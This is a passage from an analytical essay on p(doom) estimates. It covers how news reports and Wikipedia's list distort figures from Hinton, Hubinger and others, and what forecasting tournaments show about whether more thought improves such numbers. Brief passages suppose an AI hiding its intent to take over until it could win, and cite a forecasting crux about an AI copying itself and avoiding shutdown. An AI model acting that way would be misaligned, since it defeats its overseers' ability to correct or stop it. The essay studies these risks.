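Reporters can also present a nearly unchanged estimate as news. After Geoffrey Hinton appeared on BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme in December 2024, the Guardian reported in its headline that the "godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of AI wiping out humanity over the next 30 years. In the exchange quoted in the article, Hinton was asked whether he had changed his mind about a one in ten chance of catastrophe. He answered "Not really", then gave 10% to 20%. When the guest editor, the former chancellor Sajid Javid, remarked that he was going up, Hinton replied "If anything" and explained that people have never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

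Hinton had already given 10 to 20% that June, so he was accurate when he began his answer with "Not really". The headline had some basis, since the question mentioned 10%, his answer went up to 20%, and he half agreed with Javid. But even a real move from 10% to the middle of his range would have added only 0.46 to his log-odds. Hinton did say in the interview that AI was advancing much faster than he had expected, and a headline could have accurately reported that change of mind.

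In September 2026, Scribner wrote that Hinton had "more recently" put the risk at 10 to 20%, and then quoted his remark to CNN about wild guesses. In that interview the presenter, not Hinton, gave the range, but the quote did show Scribner's readers what Hinton thinks of such estimates.

### Why a guess looks like a calculation in print

Joe Carlsmith worked through six steps in a long report to estimate the risk of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and in 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Hubinger estimated the risk that AI kills everyone by 2036. Readers can go through Carlsmith's steps, but Hubinger's post contains none. A headline could still describe both numbers in the same words. It has room for a percentage, but even a list of Carlsmith's steps would take a paragraph. Paul Christiano's estimates came with more detail than most, and they still led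 to conflicting headlines.

When an estimate comes without any working, reporters describe the person who gave it. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argues that when journalists and other non-technical people hear "10%" from Anthropic's alignment science lead, they assume it is an expert estimate, although no established field has a record of predicting such an event. Shendruk makes the same complaint, that people are "being asked to trust the source, not the method". A reporter can quickly confirm that Hubinger wrote the post and has the job he claims, but nobody can quickly confirm that the risk is above 10%.

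Hubinger's career gives a rough idea of how much his job affects the attention his warnings get. Reporter.gr's *Πόσο ρεαλιστικές είναι οι προβλέψεις για αφανισμό της ανθρωπότητας σε 10 χρόνια;*, which relays a Washington Post article, describes a 2022 talk in which he said he expected that an AI system which believed it could kill us would do so. He was three years out of university and worked for a little-known nonprofit, and hardly anyone noticed. His similar warning in 2026 drew tens of millions of views, and state and federal lawmakers repeated it.

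The test is imperfect because AI had also changed. By 2026 AI agents had broken into companies' servers, and Sara Hooker, a former Google DeepMind researcher, said the public was already growing anxious when the latest warnings came. Axios counted more than 110 million views for Coxon's post, though he was not well known. Still, the same article suggests that the story became far bigger once someone in Hubinger's position agreed with him.

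Hubinger's position gives his estimate some weight, because a person who spends every day testing AI systems may know things that outsiders don't. But Nathan Lambert, formerly of the Allen Institute for AI, warned in the Washington Post's article that people who have been right about recent trends in technology can still be wrong about more speculative matters. Hubinger's job best qualifies him to make a different claim in his post, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Eastern Eye, whose headline described the companies as "knowing", made this point in its article and called the missing plan more alarming than the prediction.

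Axios also thinks the audience matters. Inside an AI company, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe. Airlines have long records of flights and crashes, so an aviation engineer's percentage is normally based on counts of past events. A journalist who reports Hubinger's figure without comment lets readers assume that it is too.

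Journalists had good reason to report the post. It is news when the person responsible for alignment research at a leading AI company says publicly that its technology may well kill everyone, whatever the basis of the number. The post was also awkward for his employer, which was weeks away from selling shares to the public, and people argued over whether it was a blunder or a marketing ploy. Almost at once, Darren Jones, a former British minister, cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a treaty on AI, which he sent to the prime minister and the heads of the United Nations and the OECD. Readers needed to know what Hubinger had written to follow the debate.

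This defence justifies reporting the number, but not changing it or letting readers assume that Hubinger had calculated it. A reporter could have written one equally newsworthy sentence saying that Hubinger puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2036 above 10% and hasn't explained how he arrived at that figure.

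## What lists of estimates do with a number

A list can keep a number in front of readers for years, whereas newspapers drop a story after a few weeks. Wikipedia's *P(doom)* includes a table of estimates that had 39 rows on 29 November 2026, ranging from Marc Andreessen's 0% to Roman Yampolskiy's 99.999999%. The article warns that people have different outcomes in mind, but it puts all the percentages in a single column headed "P(doom)".

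### Where the 39 numbers come from

Sorting the rows by their main reference gives these counts:

| Main reference | Rows |
|---|---|
| News or magazine article, usually reporting a remark | 17 |
| Podcast, video or transcript | 15 |
| Post on X | 4 |
| Something longer that the person wrote | 3 |

A few rows could fit in other categories. Evan Hubinger's row counts as a news article because it cites CNBC, although he posted his estimate on X. The philosopher Toby Ord published his 10% estimate in his book *The Precipice*, but his row cites Australia's ABC.

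The three longer pieces are a post by Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, a set of emailed answers from Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and a newsletter by the statistician Nate Silver. Neither Karnofsky nor Legg was presenting an estimate he had worked out. Destiny, who is listed at 5%, told his interviewer that he was "vibing it out". Most of the people who have worked out an estimate are missing from the table, including Joe Carlsmith, Katja Grace and Nate Soares. Eli Lifland, who gave a probability for each of Carlsmith's steps, was listed at 35–40% in an August 2025 copy of Wikipedia, but editors have since removed his row.

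A few sources supply much of the table. Four rows come from *Doom Debates*, and at least five come from one Fast Company article, *P(doom) is AI’s latest apocalypse metric. Here’s how to calculate your score* (2023).

The table has no columns for the event, the period or the condition, though some footnotes give them. Even on a generous count, six rows include an event, four include a period, two include a condition, and 31 include none of the three. When a row has no condition, readers can't tell whether the estimate is unconditional or the table left the condition out.

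Editors have also removed details about what an estimate covers and assumes. In May 2025, Wikipedia noted in a footnote that Geoffrey Hinton's figure covered 30 years and assumed that governments would not regulate AI strongly. The current row omits the period and the condition, though it is better in one respect, because it separates his independent impression from his all-things-considered estimate.

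### Wrong dates

Legg's row in the table gives "c. 5–50%" and the date 23 May 2025, which is when an editor looked up an answer he wrote in 2011. An interviewer had asked him how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. Legg replied that extinction within a year of human-level AI is very different from extinction within a million years. For extinction within a year, he wrote "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. The table presents these figures as the ends of a range, but Legg gave them as examples while explaining that he had no estimate.

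The date listed for Andreessen is also the day an editor retrieved the source, three months after the New Yorker published it. Fast Company published its article on 7 December 2023. The table gives that date for two of the people in the article, but 12 July 2023 for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, presumably because someone misread 7/12. The table dates Ord's 10% to a 2023 article, published three years after his book.

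Dario Amodei's row combines an old number with a new date. The August 2025 copy listed him at 10–25%, citing reports from 2023. The current row keeps that range but dates it to September 2025, when an Axios headline gave his estimate as 25%.

Because of these mistakes, someone using the table to compare opinion before and after the release of GPT-4 would put Legg's and Ord's estimates in the wrong group.

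### Wrong numbers and wrong names

Karnofsky's row gives 10–90%, but this is not his estimate. He wrote that, if people develop transformative AI very soon, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10% or above 90%. His own estimate could be 15% or 85%. A footnote quotes the passage. The row still gave 50% in March 2026, a figure that the August 2025 copy took from an article in The Spectator.

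Yann LeCun's "<0.01%" is someone else's conversion of his claim that AI is less likely than an asteroid to wipe us out, though he may well accept the figure. Such a conversion requires choosing a probability for the asteroid and a time period. If an asteroid big enough to kill everyone arrives once in 100 million years, the chance in any one century is 0.0001%, a hundred times lower than the limit in the table.

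Elon Musk's range in Wikipedia's list seems to combine figures from several occasions. The list gave 10–20% in May 2025 and 10–30% by June, but the row still cites only an article with 20% in its headline. Combining the figures makes them look like the limits of a single belief.

The ends of Yampolskiy's range, 99.9% and 99.999999%, differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the chance of survival is 100,000 times higher at the lower end. In log-odds, the two ends are 11.5 apart, which is further than 1% is from 99%.

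Lists can also attribute a number to the wrong person. Wikipedia credits the podcaster Lex Fridman with 10%, citing the sentence "I would say my p(doom) is about 10%" in the transcript of his interview with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. The maker of a search tool for podcasts credits Pichai with about 10%, apparently based on the same sentence. Unless both men gave that figure, one of the lists has the wrong name.

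Yoshua Bengio's listed estimate changed twice although he had said nothing new. It was 20% in the May 2025 copy, 50% in the August 2025 and March 2026 copies, and 20% again by November 2026. Each change was 1.39 in log-odds. Every version cites the same article, ABC News' *AI’s dark in-joke* (2023). The footnote in the older copies quotes the two inputs to his estimate, including a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, but not his final estimate. An editor probably mistook that 50% for the final estimate. The current footnote quotes both the inputs and the final estimate.

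In August 2025 the table had an entry, since removed, that put the computer scientist Richard Sutton at 0%, with a note that he does not consider human extinction necessarily bad. Someone who expected AI to replace humanity and welcomed that outcome could have got the same 0% as someone who thought it impossible.

### Lists that record more

In 2020 Michael Aird, then a researcher at Convergence Analysis, collected every estimate of existential risk he could find. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, he combined a literature review by three other researchers with estimates from elsewhere. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020), he explains that people kept quoting one informal survey from 2008, which had only 13 participants. He thought the survey had influenced his own choice of career.

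Aird's post opens with a blank spreadsheet so that readers can write down their own estimates before seeing anyone else's. He warns that many entries are little more than quick guesses, and that the people who make them tend to be unusually worried. He adds on the database's cover sheet that the estimates are unlikely to be independent, since many of the people had seen each other's numbers, and that it is often hard to tell exactly what someone was estimating. He converted all the estimates to percentages but kept the original form in brackets.

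Aird also left cells empty when a quotation gave no number. A reader suggested one in which someone seemed to expect humanity to be wiped out this century. Aird could have entered it as "above 50%", but he added the words and left the estimate blank. Lists should also have quoted LeCun's remark about an asteroid without assigning it a number.

AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* builds on Aird's work and has 25 rows for 15 people. Every row states what the person was estimating, and whether it is their most recent estimate. This makes room for several answers from one person. The researcher Adam Gleave has three, for the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm:

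- 60–70% without AI safety efforts
- 30–40% with middling efforts
- 10–20% with the best efforts

In a table with one cell per person, any of these could have become his p(doom).

The extra column also helps in comparing two estimates from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. AI Impacts lists him at 2% in 2023, and Wikipedia lists him at 5–50% in October 2026. The 2% was for the race to build generative AI playing a central part in human extinction. The later range covers all kinds of ways in which humans doom themselves with AI as one of the causes, and he said it depended on the definition. He may also have become more worried, but we can't tell that from estimates of two different outcomes.

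AI Impacts' list has a better layout but still contains mistakes. It gives Rohin Shah's estimate as a 10% chance that things don't go well without extra safety work. That matches the question he was asked, but he later said he had meant only human extinction caused by AI systems working against people. The page also gives Paul Christiano's 2019 figure as his most recent, though it was last edited seven months after his 2023 post.

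Aird last updated his list in May 2023, and AI Impacts last changed its page that December, but Wikipedia's table had entries from October 2026. Working out which event an estimate refers to and what condition it assumes takes much longer than copying a percentage, so it isn't surprising that Wikipedia's less careful table is the most current.

### Who gets onto a list

The maker of the podcast search tool had indexed 392 episodes, mostly from shows about AI safety, and announced the tool with estimates from 10% to 99%. A reader objected that people who appear on such shows, or who use the term p(doom), tend to have higher estimates than people who don't, and the maker agreed. LeCun and the computer scientist Andrew Ng seldom appear on those shows, and when people with their views do, they usually dispute the question instead of giving a number.

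Wikipedia's table has a similar problem, and its rows clearly don't represent the field. In 13 of the 39 rows, the estimate, or the low end of its range, is 50% or higher. The same article cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave 5% for extinction or a similarly severe loss of power within 100 years, though the comparison is rough because the rows cover many different events. The table also has no way to record a refusal. Amodei declined to give CNN a figure in September 2026, but his row still has one.

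Selection also affects low estimates. When Ben Garfinkel put the risk at 0.1–1%, Aird told him it was the second-lowest estimate he had come across. Garfinkel thought it was low for someone working on AI safety and governance, but not uniquely low. Both may be right, because Aird's database could include only people who had published a number.

Even a list of full quotations depends on which ones its compiler chooses. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes Hinton as putting the risk at more than 50%. The page correctly introduces this as his personal estimate but leaves out the 10–20% he reached after considering other people's views.

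### Sorting, averaging and copying

PauseAI, which campaigns for a pause in AI development, ranks people from most to least worried in its *List of p(doom) values*. It places their estimates among the risks of familiar dangers, such as one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest, and a shark attack in a given year. PauseAI warns on the same page that people use different definitions and often don't say what period their estimate covers. But readers have to ignore that warning to use the ranking, because the yearly risk of a shark attack can't be compared with a risk that has no stated period.

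Ranges are even harder to sort. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive, has given 5–50%. PauseAI ranks him above Bengio, who is at 20%, perhaps because it used the midpoint of Shear's range, 27.5%. Shear never gave that number, and his range also includes figures well below Bengio's. An entry such as ">0%", which Wikipedia lists for Sam Altman, has no natural place in a ranking.

Averaging goes wrong for a more basic reason. These three rows are all in Wikipedia's table, and Geoffrey Irving, in the last one, is an AI safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind:

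| Row | Figure | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years from 2026 | None stated |
| Christiano | 50% | Humanity irreversibly messes up its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | Unclear |
| Irving | 50% | Not stated | Not stated | Somebody creates superintelligence |

Counting Hubinger's lower limit as 10%, the average is about 37%, but it isn't the probability of any single event because the estimates are of different things. Christiano's includes futures in which most people survive, only Hubinger's covers the period to 2036, and Irving's is conditional on superintelligence. If Irving thought superintelligence 60% likely and doom without it impossible, his unconditional estimate would be 30% and the average would fall to 30%, but the other two differences would remain.

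If one person had given unconditional probabilities for three different events, the average of those probabilities would be the share of the events that the person expects to happen. The average doesn't have even that meaning when the probabilities come from three people.

Compilers also copy from one another. Globaia's *Scenarios · takeoff · p(doom)* refers readers to PauseAI and Wikipedia for more references. PauseAI's list prompted Yampolskiy to link to it in a post and write that he was at 99.999999%, and another list then used that figure as the top of his range.

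Copying an estimate can drop its qualifications. An older version of PauseAI's page explained that the estimate from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was specifically for an AI takeover, but the later page omits this. *xrisk questions*, a data file that prepares Aird's entries for a forecast aggregator, keeps his note that one 0.2% estimate seems to concern a global catastrophe, although an earlier review implied extinction. A program that reads only the probabilities would miss that note. Globaia avoids a similar mistake by not converting AI researchers' 10% into a yearly risk, because their survey set no date.

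### The case for keeping lists

Aird thought that numbers, despite their faults, were probably much better than words such as "plausible". He also hoped that seeing a wide range of estimates would keep readers from relying on a single one, because the anchoring effects of different estimates would partly cancel out. That seems right for a reader who has seen only one survey. But the effects won't cancel out if most of the people on the list are unusually worried, or if they took their numbers from each other.

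Without a list, people have to guess what others think. When Asya Bergal wrote up Shah's interview, she called his estimate of a 90% chance of safety unusually high. A reader asked for her evidence, and worried that such remarks lead people to adopt a view because they think respected colleagues hold it. Bergal replied that it was her impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were worried about AI, and that she would be interested in data.

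Lists that link to their sources also let readers check the entries. Readers can follow Wikipedia's references to find that Legg was writing in 2011 or that Karnofsky wasn't giving his own estimate. This makes such a list useful as an index, even when its percentages are unreliable.

### What a list should record

*We made a map of the doom debate* describes a website that records an event, a period, and separate probabilities for the event in worlds where AI makes it more likely and in worlds where it doesn't. That covers the question well, but a list of other people's statements also has to record how each person came to make theirs. Legg's entry could look like this:

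| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact words | "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |
| Kind of figure | Two examples, not a range |
| Event | Human extinction |
| Period | Within a year of something like human-level AI |
| Condition | People build the AI badly |
| Date of the statement | 2011 |
| Original source | Emailed answers to an interviewer |
| Who suggested the number | Legg |
| Working | None |
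| Own view, or after weighing others' | Not stated |
| Later estimates, or confirmation | None recorded |

A compiler should write "not stated" instead of guessing at missing details. When someone gives a new estimate, the compiler should add a new row and keep the old one. A short email to the speaker could fill many of the gaps.

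## Whether more thought makes the number better

Nobody can check a p(doom) estimate in time to use the result. But researchers have scored hundreds of thousands of forecasts about other events, and those scores show where extra effort makes forecasts more accurate.

### Forecasts that can be scored

Most of the evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, which the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock ran with colleagues from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by US intelligence. Volunteers gave probabilities for political events, such as a leader leaving office by a certain date, and could revise them until the question closed. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

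In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events. People who took longer over their forecasts were more accurate. Frequent updating predicted accuracy better, with a correlation of about 0.5 between how often people revised their forecasts and how accurate they were. But the volunteers chose how hard to work, so some of the diligent ones might have done well anyway. Frequent updaters also benefited from news that arrived shortly before a question closed, when the answer was often nearly clear. People estimating the risk of extinction by 2100 don't yet have such late evidence to use.

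Random assignment gives firmer evidence. Welton Chang and colleagues report in *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016) that a probability tutorial lasting less than an hour improved volunteers' Brier scores by 6 to 11% over four years, compared with untrained volunteers. Putting people in teams to share information and argue about their reasons also helped.

To test whether fine distinctions between probabilities are worth making, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues rounded 888,328 forecasts from the tournament to the coarse steps that phrases like "very likely" stand for, then scored them again (*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, 2018). Accuracy fell consistently, even when they left out extreme probabilities and short-term questions. But according to Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015), the best forecasters lost accuracy when researchers rounded their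 answers to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little even at the nearest 20. So the difference between 40% and 43% can be meaningful, but only if the forecaster has shown that they can make such fine distinctions.

*Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), by Ville Satopää and colleagues, examines why the training and the teams worked. Its model treats a forecaster as someone reading clues about an event. Bias is a tendency to read the clues too high or too low across many questions. Information is how closely the readings follow what happens, and noise is variation in the readings that is unrelated to the outcome. The model estimates all three from the forecasts and results. Roughly half the gain in accuracy came from less noise, and the rest came about equally from less bias and more information. This is a little surprising, since the tutorial's designers had mainly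 wanted to reduce bias.

### Averaging one's own guesses

A person can also reduce noise without consulting anyone else. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler asked 428 people to guess numerical facts, such as the percentage of the world's airports that are in the United States. They then asked everyone for a second guess, either immediately or three weeks later. The average of a person's two guesses tended to be more accurate than either guess alone. An immediate second guess gave about a tenth of the benefit of asking another person, and one made three weeks later gave about a third.

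Suppose a person's error consists of a constant part b and a random part with variance σ². The expected squared error of one guess is b² + σ². If the random parts of two guesses are independent, averaging the guesses reduces this to b² + σ²/2. An immediate second guess helps less because people remember the first one, so the random parts of the two guesses aren't independent. Averaging in somebody else's guess helps more because that person's constant error is usually different.

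Averaging two answers from the same person works well when noise is the main problem. If someone's p(doom) varies with a standard deviation of 0.6 in log-odds and has no constant error, averaging halves the expected squared error. If the same person is also consistently wrong by 2 in log-odds, averaging still halves the noise variance but lowers the expected squared error only from 4.36 to 4.18, or about 4%.

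Shendruk complains that averaging many people's estimates turns "a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number". Averaging clearly helps on questions that researchers can score. But it can't remove an error that everybody shares, so she may be right about p(doom) if most of the error in those estimates is shared. People could share an error because they read the same few authors, or because they all answered in percentages, a format that made an enormous difference to the public's estimates.

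### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, explain that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly because feedback on accuracy comes too slowly and it is hard to find earlier events that reliably indicate long-run outcomes. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was an attempt to do better. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the others were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats.

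Participants went through four stages, giving written reasons along the way:

1. They forecast alone.
2. They discussed the questions in teams, with experts and superforecasters kept apart.
3. They continued in mixed teams.
4. They read another team's forecasts and arguments, and could revise their own answers a last time.

The institute couldn't pay people for being right about 2100, so for the long-run questions it rewarded them for predicting other participants' forecasts. It also gave prizes for good explanations. Predicting others well requires understanding how they think, and there is some evidence that people who do it well are also more accurate on short-run questions. Nobody knows whether they are more accurate on long-run ones.

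The question defined extinction as a human population below 5,000. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction caused by AI by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%, which is 2.1 lower in log-odds. According to Karger and colleagues, neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion. They argue that this would be puzzling if the participants were ideal Bayesians, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their views when they are unlikely to be embarrassed by being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

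Experts and superforecasters agreed more on subjects with a long record. Scott Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that they gave similar answers about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, but disagreed about things that had never happened. Their estimates for all causes combined show the same pattern. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives medians of 20% from experts and 9% from superforecasters for a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, about a twofold difference. For extinction, the medians were 6% and 1%, a sixfold difference.

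The discussion may have been less thorough than its four-month length suggests. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part, wrote in a post shared with Alexander's readers that the debate was spread over 59 questions, and that the organisers asked people to work on at least 15 of them. He would have preferred to concentrate on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He thought the discussion produced little new after the first couple of weeks. Other participants remembered teammates who said almost nothing, and answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability of something happening by 2030 than by 2050.

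The tournament's background material could have anchored participants, just as an interviewer can anchor a guest by mentioning a figure. For the AI question, it listed seven earlier estimates and survey results, four of which were 5%. One participant suspected that people had treated Toby Ord's 10% and Joe Carlsmith's similar figure as the most pessimistic answers they could respectably give. Another guessed that about an eighth of his group had copied Carlsmith's steps and put in their own numbers.

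Other experienced forecasters gave a much higher estimate in the same year. The newsletter Future Matters reports that Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, put the chance of an existential catastrophe through an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Part of the gap arises because the XPT forecasting tournament asked only about extinction. But that can hardly explain a 66-fold difference, so the two groups must also have disagreed about AI. Carlsmith's reviewers, who had all studied the same long report, were even further apart.

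Alexander had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%. After reading the results, he lowered it to 20–25%, a drop of 0.4 to 0.7 in log-odds, and wrote that he couldn't make himself go any lower. The participants' records impressed him, but he found their arguments, as McCluskey described them, too weak to move him further.

### Weeks on a single disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, this time focusing on AI. In its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 0.12% among 11 sceptics and 20% among 11 worried participants, a gap of 5.3 in log-odds. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

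Neither group changed its mind much. According to the institute, each could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would bring them closer together. The best one they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

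They agreed far more about a broader question. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would do humanity severe harm (extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing) over the next thousand years. Both the period and the event had changed, so it isn't clear which change brought the estimates closer. Still, people who seemed to disagree about whether AI is dangerous turned out to disagree a good deal about how soon and in what way, which their estimates of 0.12% and 20% didn't show.

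Finding good cruxes takes skill. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 forecasting questions. They asked which earlier events would most change an expert's estimate of the risk, and how likely those events were. A question is useful only if the event would change the estimate substantially and is reasonably likely to happen. If an event would double someone's estimate but has a one in a thousand chance of happening, they will almost certainly learn very little from waiting for it.

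### What has been scored since

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had underestimated how fast AI would advance, the superforecasters by more.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 21.4% | 9.3% |
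| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the experts' probability by the superforecasters' in each row and multiplying the ratios gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. That greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results aren't independent. They mostly reflect one surprise, how quickly language models improved. Experts and superforecasters were also almost equally accurate across all the scored questions, which included subjects such as climate technology.

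The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, a large gain. But even on questions that closed within three years, careful individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that assumed nothing would change or that current trends would continue.

People's accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, which is the result that matters most for p(doom). If the accurate forecasters had mostly been worried, or mostly calm, that would have been a reason to move one's own estimate toward theirs.

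Correcting the superforecasters' mistake about AI progress doesn't close their gap with the experts either. In a survey after the tournament, their median for AI extinction by 2100 was 0.225%, rising to 1% assuming human-level AI arrives by 2070. So even if they had been certain that it would arrive by then, they would have stayed well below the experts' 3%. Their 0.225% was also lower than the 0.38% they gave for the same event in the tournament, by 0.5 in log-odds, though different people may have answered the second time. The institute contacted a few forecasters again in May 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and Alexander reports that they mostly kept their views.

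The Forecasting Research Institute said in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel is substantially underestimating progress. This matters for the panel's risk estimates because, in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 2% chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if progress to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. Experts who came to expect faster progress should therefore raise their overall estimate, unless the same news also made them more hopeful about safety.

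### Learning from smaller harms

Forecasters could get feedback sooner by predicting disasters much smaller than extinction. In the survey for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Both groups gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens by 2050, will happen by 2031. For the experts, this implies about a 16% chance by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25), a forecast that can be scored within five years.

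In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute extended the idea with its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, in which AI models make the forecasts. Every week, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short rationale. The published figure is the median of four models' forecasts. The forecasts cover harms ranging from incidents observable within months to the death of a tenth of humanity.

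The launch figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), next to those of the human panel.

| AI causes a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity | AI models, September 2026 | Human experts, May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |

The individual models' estimates for 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Harford's account of the project reported less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, with 8.5% for a catastrophe from any cause by 2050. The first and last of these match the launch figures, but the middle one doesn't, perhaps because he looked at a later week's run. He liked the smaller thresholds because people can observe small losses, which "might well tell us something about larger risks".

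Skill at forecasting small AI disasters might carry over to large ones if both have the same causes and the large ones are just rarer. A forecaster who is good at predicting AI accidents that cost a billion dollars would then probably also know something about accidents that cost a trillion. But extinction could come about differently. A system that meant to take over would have a reason to cause no trouble until it could win, so there might be no small disasters beforehand. And some members of the human panel expected warning shots to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity died.

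The thresholds also mix deaths and money. One is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damages, which equates one death with $2.2 million. A series of bank frauds could reach that threshold without any deaths, and would be little evidence of whether AI systems could kill everyone.

The models have a good record on ordinary questions, and in July 2026 one of them matched the accuracy of superforecasters on the institute's own benchmark. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cautions that it isn't known how far this success extends to other kinds of question. About a year earlier, the institute had found that AI models did significantly worse on conditional forecasts, which AIRO partly depends on. It includes, for instance, an estimate of how much the risk rises if AI improves faster than expected, which at launch was a factor of 1.42 for a catastrophe by 2030. The estimates may also be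 partly circular, because a model that reads the web to estimate the risk can come across the p(doom)s of Geoffrey Hinton and others and repeat them.

Other careful exercises give much higher figures for harms of moderate size. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports in full the MIT FutureTech survey that Scribner reproduced in Axios. The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer, see how the group answered, and answer again. After three rounds, the 272 experts gave 18 of 24 separate risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030, such as over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸). They aren't independent, since one cyberattack could count under several headings, but it is hard to see that overlap lowering the figure to anything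 near the other panel's 16% for a single large event. Asking about 24 risks one at a time may have made each seem likelier. Three rounds of reflection wouldn't correct for that, because every round used the same list.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor attribute the problem to the subject being forecast. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they point out that these estimates, unlike almost every other forecast a policymaker sees, don't come from a validated method. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel.

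### Public statements and surveys

Ideally, we would compare people's offhand estimates of AI risk with the estimates they give in a structured exercise. The closest comparison available is of predictions about when human-level AI will arrive. AI Impacts compared predictions that people had volunteered in public with survey answers, using a collection of predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had started. The public predictions put human-level AI earlier than the survey answers did, by about a decade or a little less.

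Different people made the two sets of predictions, so the difference between them doesn't show that people exaggerate more when they speak freely than when they fill in a survey. Someone who expects human-level AI soon has more reason to write about it, whereas a researcher who thinks it is a century away may never mention the subject until surveyed. Survey answers don't necessarily involve more thought either, since a respondent can fill in a date in seconds.

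Selection affects the structured exercises too. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which worry about AI is common. Some of the gap between the groups' estimates could have existed before anyone had thought about the questions.

To separate the effect of thinking from the effect of who is answering, researchers would have to ask a random group of people for an estimate on the spot, give half of them several weeks to study the question, and then ask everyone again. Those who had studied would probably know which event they were estimating, and their answers would probably vary less from day to day. The tournament suggests that many of them would also end up near their first estimates.

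The experiment still couldn't show whose answers were closer to the truth, and waiting until 2100 would hardly help. The superforecasters gave humanity a 99.62% chance of surviving until then and the experts gave it 97%, so survival would favor the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03. If humanity survives, someone who had been evenly divided between the two groups would be 50.7% confident that the superforecasters had been right.

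## How much weight each kind deserves

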